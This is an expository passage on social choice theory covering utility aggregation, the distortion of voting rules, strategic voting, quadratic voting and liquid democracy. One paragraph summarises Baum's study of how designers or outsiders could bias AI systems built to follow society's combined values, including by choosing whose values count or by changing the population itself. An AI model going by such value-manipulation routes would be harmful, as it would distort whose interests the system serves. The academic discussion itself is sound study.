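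Choosing the weights raises the question of comparisons between people again. The philosopher John Broome held that Harsanyi's theorem presupposes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. On that view, the co-operative can learn from the theorem that it should add its members' utilities, but not how much each member's utility should count. If it can compare members' well-being, and holds that it makes no difference which member has which level, it must measure everyone's utility on the same scale.

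Sen objects that the sum need not be a sum of well-being, since these utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, but if one has all ten units and the other none, the total is 3.16. A group that satisfied all three premises would then favour the worse-off, which classical utilitarianism does not do. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) reconsiders the objection and rejects one attempt to overcome it with formal measurement theory. Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that "amounts" of well-being have no precise meaning until somebody supplies one, and that expected utility is a reasonable candidate.

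The premises can also be disputed. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. A group that follows expected utility theory cannot prefer the coin toss when it finds the two outcomes equally good. The third premise is much less appealing when people disagree about the probabilities. For example, the fact that both would-be duellists described earlier prefer to fight is a poor reason to call the duel good for the pair.

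### What rankings cost

Few people could state their utilities as numbers. Abramowitz (2021), in *Deciding Who, What, Why, and How*, calls such numbers an unnatural way to express preferences in many settings. Most research in this area assumes that voters supply only rankings. *Distortion* measures how much utility the group can lose as a result. It is the total utility of the best option divided by the total utility of the chosen option, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 2 means that the group might get only half the utility it could have had.

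Suppose each member of the co-operative values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and their middle choice anywhere from 0 to 1. If the rule picks A, the worst case is that the 75 members who rank B second value it at 1. B's total is then 100 against A's 40, a ratio of 2.5. If the rule picks C, the worst ratio is 100 to 35, or 2.86. If it picks B, the worst case is that those 75 members value B at 0, while B's own supporters value C at 1. C's total is then 60 against B's 25, a ratio of 2.4, so B is narrowly the safest choice.

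A rule's distortion is its worst result over all possible profiles. The standard model makes each voter's utilities add up to one, because otherwise a single voter with enormous utilities could decide the outcome. With *m* options, plurality's distortion is then at most *m*². The plurality winner has at least 1/*m* of the first choices, and a first choice is worth at least 1/*m* to the person who makes it, so the winner averages at least 1/*m*² per voter, while no option can average more than 1. With nine options, plurality therefore guarantees only 1/81 of the best total. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, reports that the distortion of any rule without an element of chance grows at least as fast as *m*², while the best lotteries have a distortion of about √*m*.

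Plurality does better on this measure than the Borda count. The Borda count's distortion has no finite bound, because it can elect an option that is everyone's second choice and worth nothing to anyone. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, argue that this odd result comes from assuming that voters never make mistakes. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter ranks X above Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the difference in utility and β measures accuracy. When β is 5, a voter puts two options in the right order 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time if they differ by 0.9. In a large electorate, vote shares therefore reveal how much people care. The Borda count's distortion is then at most about 5.1, however many options there are, while plurality's can reach about 49 with 100 options. The result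 depends on β being the same for everyone. If some voters are more careless than others, their carelessness will look like indifference in the vote shares.

*Metric distortion* replaces utilities with distances. Voters and options are points on an unknown map, and each voter ranks the nearest option first. The aim is to choose an option whose total distance from the voters is small. Distortion is now the chosen option's total divided by the smallest total possible. Adding up distances in this way assumes that how poorly an option suits one person can be compared with how poorly it suits another.

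No rule that always picks a definite winner can have a metric distortion below 3. Suppose that two options, X and Y, lie 4 km apart, and that one voter prefers X and another prefers Y. X's supporter may live at X and Y's supporter halfway between the two, in which case the total distance is 0 + 2 = 2 km to X and 4 + 2 = 6 km to Y. The mirror image, with Y's supporter at Y and X's supporter halfway, fits the same ballots. So whichever option the rule picks, its total distance may be three times the other's. A coin toss gives an expected total of 4 km, which is only twice the minimum.

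In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule that achieves 3. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a much simpler one, *Plurality Veto*. Each option starts with one token for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a token from their least favourite option that still has one, and the last option with a token wins. In the co-operative, A has 40 tokens and 60 members who rank it last, while C has 35 tokens and 40 members who rank it last. A and C both run out of tokens whatever order the members take their turns in, so B wins.

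Lotteries can achieve lower distortion. Drawing one member at random and adopting their first choice has a distortion just under 3. Researchers lowered this to 2.753 in 2024 and 2.5 in 2026. Shah then reached 2.1441 with proofs obtained from a language model. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reached 2.1248, and its main ideas also came from language models. Its rule belongs to a family that picks the winner from a lottery designed to withstand challengers. One simple version has a distortion of 7/3. If we draw two options from its lottery, a random voter prefers any given challenger to both of them at most a third of the time.

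*Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) also gives the figures for lotteries that use less than full rankings:

| What the rule sees | Lottery? | Best possible metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | No | 3 |
| Full rankings | Yes | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| The vote shares in each pairwise contest | Yes | 3 |
| Only who won each pairwise contest | Yes | 4 |

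Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, point out that lotteries over many options are hard to explain and audit, and may include options that most voters find unacceptable. They prove that a lottery over two options is always enough to bring distortion below 3, though in general only by a minute amount. When one option has many first choices, they give an explicit formula. For the co-operative, it yields a 53% chance of A and a 47% chance of B, with a distortion of at most 2.58. The 60 members who rank A last may still object to this lottery.

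These worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to a typical vote. They are more useful for ruling out methods. With nine options, for example, plurality's metric distortion is 17, while Plurality Veto's is 3. But *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) shows that Plurality Veto does very badly when voters' utilities are not distances on a map, so the choice of model matters. According to Shah, asking voters even a few questions about their exact utilities, on top of a ranking, can reduce distortion sharply.

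### When a false ballot pays

All these bounds assume honest ballots, but voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. C wins the co-operative's run-off because B, with 25 first choices, drops out. Suppose eight of A's supporters, who rank B second and C last, put B first instead. A now has 32 first choices, B has 33 and C has 35, so A drops out and B beats C by 65 to 35.

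Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond run-offs. Suppose a rule accepts every possible profile, always picks a single winner, lets each of at least three options win in some profile, and is not a dictatorship. Then in some profile, a single voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In the example, that voter is the eighth to switch. After seven have switched, A still leads B by 33 to 32 and C still wins, so the eighth ballot decides the result.

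Some groups' decisions fall outside the theorem's conditions. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true of choosing the median favourite when preferences are single-peaked, as the co-operative's are. A member who wants A is already on A's side of the median favourite, B, and can move the median only by claiming to want C, which would move it further from A.

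Voters also need to know how others will vote to gain from a false ballot. With seven switchers instead of eight, A's supporters would have achieved nothing. Few voters know the other ballots that precisely, though they can learn more when voting stays open for weeks and everyone can watch the running totals. For some rules, even a voter who knew every ballot might face an impractically long calculation to find the best lie. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees question whether all such voting is wrong. They call a vote sincere when it backs a compromise that the voter really prefers to the likely winner. By that standard, the eight members did nothing wrong, and neither did Ralph Nader's supporters if they voted for Al Gore as such a compromise in the 2000 US presidential election.

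Asking for utilities instead of rankings makes lying easier. In the 0.1 case, A wins with 40 points to C's 37.5. B's 25 supporters like C slightly better than A, and if each of them reports 0.3 for C instead of 0.1, C wins with 42.5. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed giving each option the median of its grades instead of the total. If five people give a project 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, its grade is 5, and the person who gave 9 cannot raise it by giving 10. This discourages people from exaggerating their grades, but they can again have a reason to misreport when the group uses the grades to pick a winner. The grades are also meaningless unless everyone means the same thing by a 7.

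### Charging people for changing the result

Another approach is to make exaggeration expensive. Under the *pivot mechanism*, also known as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person reports what a project is worth to them in money. The project goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changed the decision then pays an amount equal to the loss this caused everyone else.

| Member | Value of the project | Total for the other two | Decision without this member | Payment |
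|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | −20 | No | 20 |
| 2 | +20 | −10 | No | 10 |
| 3 | −40 | +50 | Yes | 0 |

The values add up to +10, so the project goes ahead. Without member 1 the total would have been −20, so member 1 pays 20. Member 2 pays 10 for the same reason. Member 3 did not change the decision and pays nothing.

Members do best by reporting honestly here because a member's report affects whether they pay but not how much. Member 1 is in effect offered the project for 20, and should accept only if it is worth more than that to them. If it were worth only 15, an honest report would stop the project, while reporting 30 would make them pay 20 for it. Member 3 could block the project by claiming a loss of 60, but would then have to pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

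The example also shows why groups rarely use this mechanism. The members gain a total of 10 from the project but pay 30 in charges, which leaves them 20 worse off than without it. Refunding the charges would make up the loss, but refunds that depend on people's reports can give them a new reason to lie. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no mechanism of this kind can always make honesty each person's best strategy, always choose the option with the highest total value and always balance its budget.

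Collusion is easy. If members 1 and 2 agree to report +41 each, the project would still go ahead if either one were removed, so neither pays anything. Member 1 could also get the project free by opening two accounts and reporting +41 from each. The mechanism also measures preferences in money, and 40 may matter much less to a rich member than to a poor one, for whom it could be a week's food.

### Quadratic voting

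*Quadratic voting* replaces that calculation with set prices for votes. One vote on an issue costs one credit, two votes cost four, and *x* votes cost *x*². To see why the price is a square, suppose an issue is worth *v* to a member who thinks that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. Casting *x* votes brings an expected benefit of *pvx* and costs *x*². The member should keep buying votes until the next one costs as much as the expected benefit it adds, which happens at *x* = *pv*/2, so the number of votes is proportional to how much the member cares. At a fixed price per vote, people who cared enough to buy one would buy as many as they could.

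Suppose 60 members mildly oppose a proposal and value the issue at 1 each, while 40 support it and value it at 2 each. The proposal loses an ordinary vote by 60 to 40. If each member instead buys votes in proportion to how strongly they care, the supporters cast 80 votes and the opponents 60, so the proposal passes. Passing it raises total utility, since the supporters gain 80 and the opponents lose 60.

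The result requires everyone to have the same belief about *p*, to act alone and to find a credit equally costly. If credits cost money, the last condition fails for the same reason as in the pivot mechanism. Most real uses therefore give everyone the same number of free credits. If the proposal is the only item on the ballot, unspent credits are worthless, so everyone spends them all. With 100 credits each, the opponents cast 600 votes and the supporters 400, and the mild majority wins after all. Free credits can show which issues a member cares about most, but not whether that member cares more than a neighbour does, because giving everyone the same budget treats them as caring equally overall.

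The best-known field trial took place in the Colorado legislature, where Democrats had to decide which spending bills to fund. In 2018 each representative had 15 votes for 15 bills. Many bills ended up with similar totals, which Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob", according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*. Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) explains that every member also had a reason to claim their own bill mattered most. In April 2019 each member instead received 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill or five on each of four, and the vote produced a clearly ordered list.

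Both House and Senate Democrats used the method in 2021, with more than 80 bills competing for $50 million (RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*). The polls continued until 2023, but they were advisory, and leaders sometimes funded low-ranked bills. RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting and helped run the polls, counts them as a success. A clear ranking is useful to someone drafting a budget, but nobody knew the members' true valuations, so the polls do not show that members valued the top bills most. A small trial in a Brisbane council ward came closer to a controlled test by randomly assigning residents and policymakers to quadratic voting or an ordinary rating scale, but its results were only exploratory.

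The Colorado polls were also anonymous, and in January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that this broke the state's open meetings law, which bars public bodies from taking formal action by secret ballot (The Colorado Sun (2024)). The judge called the method "a useful tool" but prohibited legislators from using it without full transparency, as Roberts reports in *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*. The ruling is easy to defend because legislators are accountable to voters, but it removes a safeguard against vote trading. When ballots are secret, members who trade votes cannot check that their partners kept the bargain.

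Such trades work well under quadratic voting, where the number of votes a member casts for a bill is the square root of the credits spent on it. A member who spends 100 credits on one bill casts 10 votes for it. If two members who favour different bills agree to each split their 100 credits evenly between the two, each bill receives about 14 votes.

Fake identities are a worse problem, because splitting credits among more names always raises the vote total. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) gives that total as the sum of the square roots of the credits each person spends. One person with 100 credits has 10 votes. The same credits spread evenly over four accounts give 20 votes, and over 100 accounts they give 100. The gain is larger if every new account also comes with free credits. Ordinary online votes have this weakness too, since each extra account adds a vote. But under quadratic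 voting, real people can also gain by lending their names to someone else, so checking that every account belongs to a different person is not enough.

### Changing who counts

Someone who creates fake members is changing the list of people whose preferences count, rather than misreporting a preference. The theorems above take that list as given. In the co-operative, removing six of A's supporters from the list would make C win a plurality vote by 35 to 34, even if every ballot were honest.

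Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines this kind of manipulation in AI systems designed to follow the combined values of society. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and they can bias the result at each step. They might include only their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries to suit themselves, as politicians do when they gerrymander districts. Outsiders can also bias the result by changing the society that the system measures. In Baum's most extreme example, somebody kills everyone who holds rival values, and a system built to follow the values of everyone now alive would then adopt the killer's.

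A rule against this is hard to write, because not every attempt to change people's values is wrong. Teaching ethics changes them too, and Baum thinks that is good. A designer therefore needs a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. Baum argues that the standard cannot come from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designer has already allowed.

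## What happens when votes pass through a network of delegates?

Even when the list of members stays fixed, some members can gain more voting power than others because people delegate their votes to them. In liquid democracy, these delegates can also pass the votes on to someone else. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who proposed in 1884 that elected candidates could pass votes to one another.

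### Counting the weights

Suppose eight members of the co-operative vote on whether to hire an accountant. Ana delegates to Ben, and Ben and Dev both delegate to Carla. Eva and Hugo vote directly. Finn and Gita delegate to each other.

To count the votes, we follow each chain until it reaches somebody who votes. The chains from Ana, Ben and Dev all end at Carla, so her ballot has a weight of four, including her own vote. Eva and Hugo have a weight of one each. Finn's and Gita's delegations form a cycle, so their votes never reach a ballot. The system needs a rule for cycles, such as discarding both votes or asking Finn and Gita to choose again. If it discards them, and Carla votes yes while Eva and Hugo vote no, the motion passes 4 to 2.

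Suppose Ben decides to vote after all, and votes no. In LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for liquid democracy, a direct vote automatically suspends the voter's delegation (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, *Power in Liquid Democracy*, 2026). Ana's vote now stops at Ben, who has a weight of two. Carla also has a weight of two, and the motion fails by 4 to 2. Ben's delegation to Carla remains in place for the next issue.

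Ana chose Ben, but she did not choose Carla and may never have heard of her. Whether that matters depends partly on whether Carla is more likely than Ana to be right. Most research on liquid democracy has started from this question.

### Better voters, worse decisions

Some questions have a correct answer, such as which of two builders will finish a job sooner. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters are each right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The theorem implies that a group can lose accuracy by handing its votes to better judges.

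| Who decides | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 voters | 60% | about 98% |
| One delegate with all the votes | 80% | 80% |
| Three delegates with equal weight | 80% | about 90% |
| Nine delegates with equal weight | 80% | about 98% |

With three delegates, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The 101 voters do better because those who are right usually outvote those who are wrong, while no one can outvote a single delegate. The weights also matter. If one of the three delegates holds 51 of the 101 votes, the other two cannot affect the result, and the group is right 80% of the time, the same as a single delegate.

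Delegation looks much better when voters know little. If each of the 101 voters were right only 52% of the time, their majority would be right about 66% of the time, and they would be better off giving all their votes to the one delegate.

### An impossibility and a way round it

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, studied whether voters can get the benefit of delegation without this risk. They considered questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter knows some of the others and may delegate only to an acquaintance who is more likely to be right by some minimum margin. The *gain* from delegation is the chance of a correct decision with delegation minus the chance without it. Kahng and colleagues set two modest requirements. "Positive gain" means that, at every sufficiently large size, there is some electorate for which delegation improves accuracy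 by at least a fixed amount. "Do no harm" means that any loss shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

They proved that no *local* rule meets both requirements. Under a local rule, a voter decides whether to delegate, and to whom, based only on which people they know and which of those people are more competent than they are.

The simplest example is a star-shaped network. The person in the centre is right 80% of the time, and everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and knows only that person. If everyone votes directly, a large electorate is almost certain to be right. If everyone delegates to the person in the centre, the decision is right only 80% of the time, however large the electorate, even though each delegated vote went to a better judge.

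The proof also covers cautious rules, under which voters don't delegate if only one acquaintance is better informed. Under any local rule that ever helps, voters must sometimes delegate, say when they approve of *k* of the people they know. We can then build a huge network in which many voters are in that position and approve of the same *k* people. We add enough other voters to make direct voting almost certainly right, but too few to outvote the *k* delegates when they are all wrong. If each delegate is wrong with probability *q*, they are all wrong with probability *q*ᵏ, which does not shrink as the network grows.

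Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable result in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, mainly by changing the assumption about who can delegate to whom. In the earlier model, a social network limits whom each voter can delegate to, and the rule must work on every possible network, including stars. Berinsky and colleagues let every voter delegate to any other, with probabilities that may depend on competence. They also draw the voters' competence at random from a continuous distribution, which excludes specially constructed electorates.

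Under these conditions, delegation meets probabilistic versions of both requirements in three models of behaviour. In the first, voters delegate with a fixed probability and choose at random among people more competent than themselves. In the second, they choose among everybody but tend to favour the more competent. In the third, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick a delegate at random. This still helps, because the people who keep their votes are more competent than average. In the last two models, the largest weight any delegate holds grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of voters, so no delegate comes close to dominating a large vote.

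The positive result still holds if each voter knows only a limited random sample of the electorate. It does not cover communities where everyone knows the same few celebrities, as is often the case online.

Both results assume that voters make their mistakes independently. If a false rumour misleads everybody one time in ten, a majority of any size will be right at most 90% of the time. The same would be true of many software agents running on one faulty model. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) restates the two requirements so that they apply to correlated votes. It allows the gain from delegation to be tested separately for each value of a signal as well as on average, since an average can hide cases where delegation makes things worse.

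### Do people delegate in the right amount?

Berinsky and colleagues tested how real people delegate in six experiments with 168 participants, in groups whose members already knew one another. For each topic, such as architectural landmarks, participants chose between answering eight questions and delegating them to a named peer. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the experimenters could compare the two methods. People delegated 47% of the time. Less competent participants delegated more often, and delegates tended to be more competent, as the favourable models assume. But in one experiment, more than half the votes went to a single participant. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that delegation did not produce a significantly higher share of correct answers.

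Mooers and colleagues tested delegation under conditions that should favour it, because everyone knows who the experts are and the experts are better informed. They first proved that in any finite group with at least two non-experts, some delegation beats having everybody vote, provided some voters may know almost nothing. But the gain is small, and only the least informed should delegate. The table gives their predictions for groups in which experts are right 70% of the time and non-experts between 50% and 70%.

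| | Five voters, one expert | Fifteen voters, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy with the best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Accuracy with the best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

In the first experiment, 300 people took part over Zoom. In each round, the computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each person a message naming one of the colours, along with the probability that the message was accurate. Non-experts could then vote. In some sessions they could instead delegate to a random expert, and in others they could abstain. They delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as predicted, but abstained about as often as they should.

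Groups were right less often when members could delegate than under ordinary majority voting in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two methods gave the same answer more than 70% of the time, leaving few decisions on which to compare them. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and looked only at decisions on which the methods disagreed. The results were suggestive but far from conclusive, with majority voting right more often in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of 15.

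The second experiment gave participants no probabilities. On their own computers, 550 people watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. The experts were the fifth of each group with the best recent scores. The experiment had no theoretical prediction to compare with, but people in groups of five delegated more than twice as often as they abstained. Majority voting beat delegation more clearly than in the first experiment, in 87% of the simulated experiments for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for a group of 125.

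Participants overestimated the experts. In the smaller groups, they guessed that experts were right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%, compared with 58% for everyone else. But this doesn't explain why they delegated so much more often than they abstained, since the difference remained after Mooers and colleagues controlled for these beliefs. The researchers suspect that people deciding whether to delegate only compare themselves with the expert and forget that others may be delegating too. Someone deciding whether to abstain has to think about who will be left to vote. Allowing abstention may therefore be safer than allowing delegation for a group that wants to spare uninformed members from voting.

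### Super-voters in the Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to run the largest liquid democracy to date. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. One member, a linguistics professor, collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* said his "vote was like a decree". Kling and colleagues analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which contain almost 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 had at some point held more than 100, and the distribution became more unequal over time.

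The super-voters changed fewer results than one might expect from their weights. When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. They also distinguished *potential power*, having enough weight to decide a result, from *exercised power*, casting a ballot that reverses it. Powerful users reversed only about a third of the results they could have. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, perhaps because votes were public and members could withdraw a delegation at any time.

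The figures are also consistent with super-voters rarely reversing results because they share most members' opinions, rather than because they show restraint. Removing the delegated votes shows what would have happened if the people who delegated had not voted, which may differ from what would have happened if they had voted themselves. Kling and colleagues warn that super-voters who don't use their power now might use it later.

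Super-voters also kept the platform working. Members approved about 80% of the first proposals they voted on, but their approval rate fell below 50% as they gained experience. A proposal typically needed two-thirds approval to pass, and delegated votes, which were more often favourable, brought proposals up to that threshold. Whether this was a benefit is a matter of opinion, since experienced members may have had good reasons for voting no. Many users became inactive during a debate about whether super-voters made the system undemocratic.

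### Weight and power

A delegate's weight can be a poor guide to their power. In the accountant vote, before Ben stepped in, Carla held four of the six counted votes but had complete control. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the combinations of other people's votes in which that voter decides the result. By this measure, Carla had all the power and Eva and Hugo had none. In the Pirate Party, however, the index underestimated how often super-voters could decide a result. The index is calculated as if yes and no were equally likely, but members approved about 71% of proposals, so many votes landed close to the two-thirds threshold, where a large block of votes can decide the outcome.

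Grossi and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for people taking back their votes. Suppose each person with a delegation on file uses it with probability *p* and otherwise votes directly. A vote two steps away then reaches the delegate with probability *p*², one three steps away with probability *p*³, and so on. With *p* = 0.5, Carla's expected weight is 1 for herself, 0.5 each for Ben and Dev, and 0.25 for Ana, or 2.25 instead of 4. At this value of *p*, an endless chain of delegations would add only one vote to her expected weight.

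They take this as evidence that passing votes along a chain keeps power from growing without bound. But the argument depends on *p*. If people vote directly only one time in ten, Carla's expected weight is 3.61. Power therefore becomes concentrated when members stop paying attention and are least likely to notice.

### Delegates in blockchain organisations

More may be at stake in DAOs, where members usually vote with digital tokens. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs control billions of dollars and use liquid democracy. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) reports, citing three earlier studies, that a small subset of delegates controls the vast majority of voting power in DAOs. Tokens are themselves unequally distributed, so it is unclear how much of this concentration comes from delegation. The paper also reports that on Arbitrum, a blockchain network, lobbying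 markets openly sell delegated voting power for individual proposals.

The political economist Andrew Hall is more optimistic. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, he calls liquid democracy "a promising tool" that communities should experiment with. The article appeared on the site of a16z, an investment firm whose crypto research team he advises.

### Spreading the weight

*Backups.* Li and Pournaras let voters rank several delegates and add a ballot of their own, which counts only if all the delegates fail to vote or the chain forms a cycle. In their simulations, when popular delegates dropped out, this reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%. A fallback ballot could also have saved Finn's and Gita's votes. But to fill one in, voters have to form their own opinion on the issue, which delegating was supposed to make unnecessary.

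*Hiding popularity.* Randomised experiments have shown that people are more likely to endorse something that already looks popular, so visible delegations may attract more delegations. Li and Pournaras propose encrypting all delegations until voting closes and then publishing them. Like a secret ballot, this also makes votes harder to buy. In their simulations it keeps voting power dispersed, though they had to assume how strongly popularity attracts followers. But until voting closes, Ana cannot see that her vote will end up with Carla, and Carla cannot consult the people she represents because she does not know who they are. The ballots also stop being secret once the system publishes the delegations.

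*Splitting votes.* If each of the 101 voters gave a third of a vote to each of three delegates who are right 80% of the time, the group would be right 90% of the time, up from 80% with a single delegate. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, show that the delegation structures that maximise a group's accuracy can be identified if voters can split their votes, but not if each vote must go whole to one person. But voters who split their votes have to judge several people, and they gain little if all three delegates rely on the same source.

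Kahng and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by using a central procedure that limits how many votes anyone can hold. The limit must grow with the number of voters, but more slowly than the square root of that number's logarithm, which is still below 4 for a million voters. A limit this strict would overrule many people's choice of delegate. The procedure also requires information about who is more competent than whom.

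Delegation can make a correct decision less likely even when no one can cast more than two votes. Suppose the other votes are certain to leave the correct answer one vote short of winning, and the last two voters are right one-third and two-thirds of the time. If both vote, the decision is correct with probability 7/9, since only one of them needs to be right. If the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, that probability falls to 2/3. To exclude such cases, Kahng and colleagues assume that no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong.

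*Decay.* A system could also reduce a vote's weight each time somebody passes it on. If each step halved the weight, Ana's vote would add only a quarter of a vote to Carla's total, so Ana would count for less than Eva because of Ben's decision. The discount would also do little about the star network, where every delegation is direct. With 100 followers, the person in the centre would still have a weight of 51.

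### Delegating a preference

Nearly all this research assumes that there is one correct answer. Berinsky and colleagues defend the assumption for decisions that have a measurable goal, such as revenue in five years, but acknowledge that other decisions depend on subjective criteria. The co-operative's choice among A, B and C depends at least partly on such criteria. If a member prefers C because it would be near their home, no delegate can know that preference better than the member does.

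One possible standard is that delegation should produce the result the members would have reached by voting themselves. Delegation may fail this standard even when delegates' preferences are fairly close to those of the members they represent. In the co-operative, B beats C by 65 to 35. Suppose 16 of the 25 members who rank B, C, A delegate to someone who ranks C, B, A. They disagree with their delegate only about the order of B and C. But C now beats B by 51 to 49 and still beats A by 60 to 40, so the Condorcet winner changes from B to C.

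Real delegates may match their followers no better than this. On the Pirate Party's platform, members agreed with their eventual delegates on 61% of votes before delegating, compared with 51% for two random voters. Kling and colleagues infer that members did not choose delegates mainly for shared political views.

A delegate can serve members well even when the match is low. The 16 members may have delegated because they trusted the delegate's judgment about costs, and they might have switched to C themselves after reading the same documents. If so, the delegate's vote reflects what they would want on consideration better than their own ballots would have. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a delegate knew more than the members or just wanted something else.

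Li and Pournaras distinguish delegates who vote on their own preferences from those who cast a ballot combining the preferences of everyone they represent. In the simulations with what they call point ballots, delegates recovered the most accuracy when they cast the average ballot of everyone they represented. Delegates can only do this if they know what their followers want, which encrypted delegations would prevent.

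Members could also delegate only the comparisons they are unsure about, but the resulting ballot may be inconsistent. Suppose a member prefers A to B and has no opinion about C. They delegate the choice between B and C to a neighbour, who picks B, and the choice between A and C to a cousin, who picks C. The member's ballot then ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a Condorcet cycle within a single ballot.

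### Friends who think alike

People tend to choose delegates they know. People who know each other also tend to have similar preferences, a pattern sociologists call *homophily*. It arises both through *selection*, where people make friends with those who already resemble them, and through *social influence*, where friends become more alike over time.

Dhamal and Narahari (2013), in *Scalable Preference Aggregation in Social Networks*, asked 26 people in a friendship network to rank five options on each of eight questions. Some questions were personal, such as what to order in a restaurant, and others were social, such as who should be India's next prime minister. Connected people usually had the same first and last choices and differed mainly in the middle. Dhamal and Narahari suggest that friends praise or criticise the extremes and seldom discuss the rest. On social questions, even people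 who weren't connected gave similar rankings, perhaps because they followed the same news. The average pair disagreed on 30% of pairwise comparisons on social questions and 40% on personal ones, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

This similarity makes it possible to estimate a whole group's ranking from a few well-chosen members, each weighted by the number of people whose preferences are closest to theirs. Dhamal and Narahari found that this method beat random polling on personal questions, while random polling was good enough on social ones. Their survey had 26 participants, 24 of them men and all with degrees in engineering or management, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how similar friends are in general.

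Whether friends are similar because of selection or influence matters for delegation. If selection explains the similarity, a friend is a reasonable stand-in because the two would have voted alike anyway. Influence, however, may change the profile before anyone delegates. As the earlier example of a cycle showed, 11 members swapping their second and third choices is enough to leave the co-operative without a Condorcet winner. One persuasive friend might cause those swaps without receiving any delegated votes, so a cap on delegated votes would not prevent them. Selection and influence both leave friends with similar rankings, so a single survey cannot tell them apart. Researchers would need to know what people wanted before they became friends.

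## How far do people's answers depart from what they want?

To learn what people wanted before their friends influenced them, a researcher would have to ask them, and answers are imperfect evidence. Some voters misreport on purpose to get a better result, as eight of A's supporters did in the run-off. But answers can also be inaccurate when a false one would benefit nobody. Because the causes differ, a remedy for one may not help with another.

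### Answers without opinions

In the late 1970s George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked people whether they had an opinion on the subject, a tenth or less gave one.

Philip Converse had found something similar with real issues. The same people were interviewed for an American survey in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and their answers from different years were only weakly related. Answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart, which suggests that opinions were not changing gradually. Converse concluded in 1964 that on some issues a minority held firm views and everyone else answered as if at random. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote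 his conclusion that many people "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on subjects that politicians have fought over for years.

Others attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen built a model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories, and found that this vagueness could account for nearly all the inconsistency.

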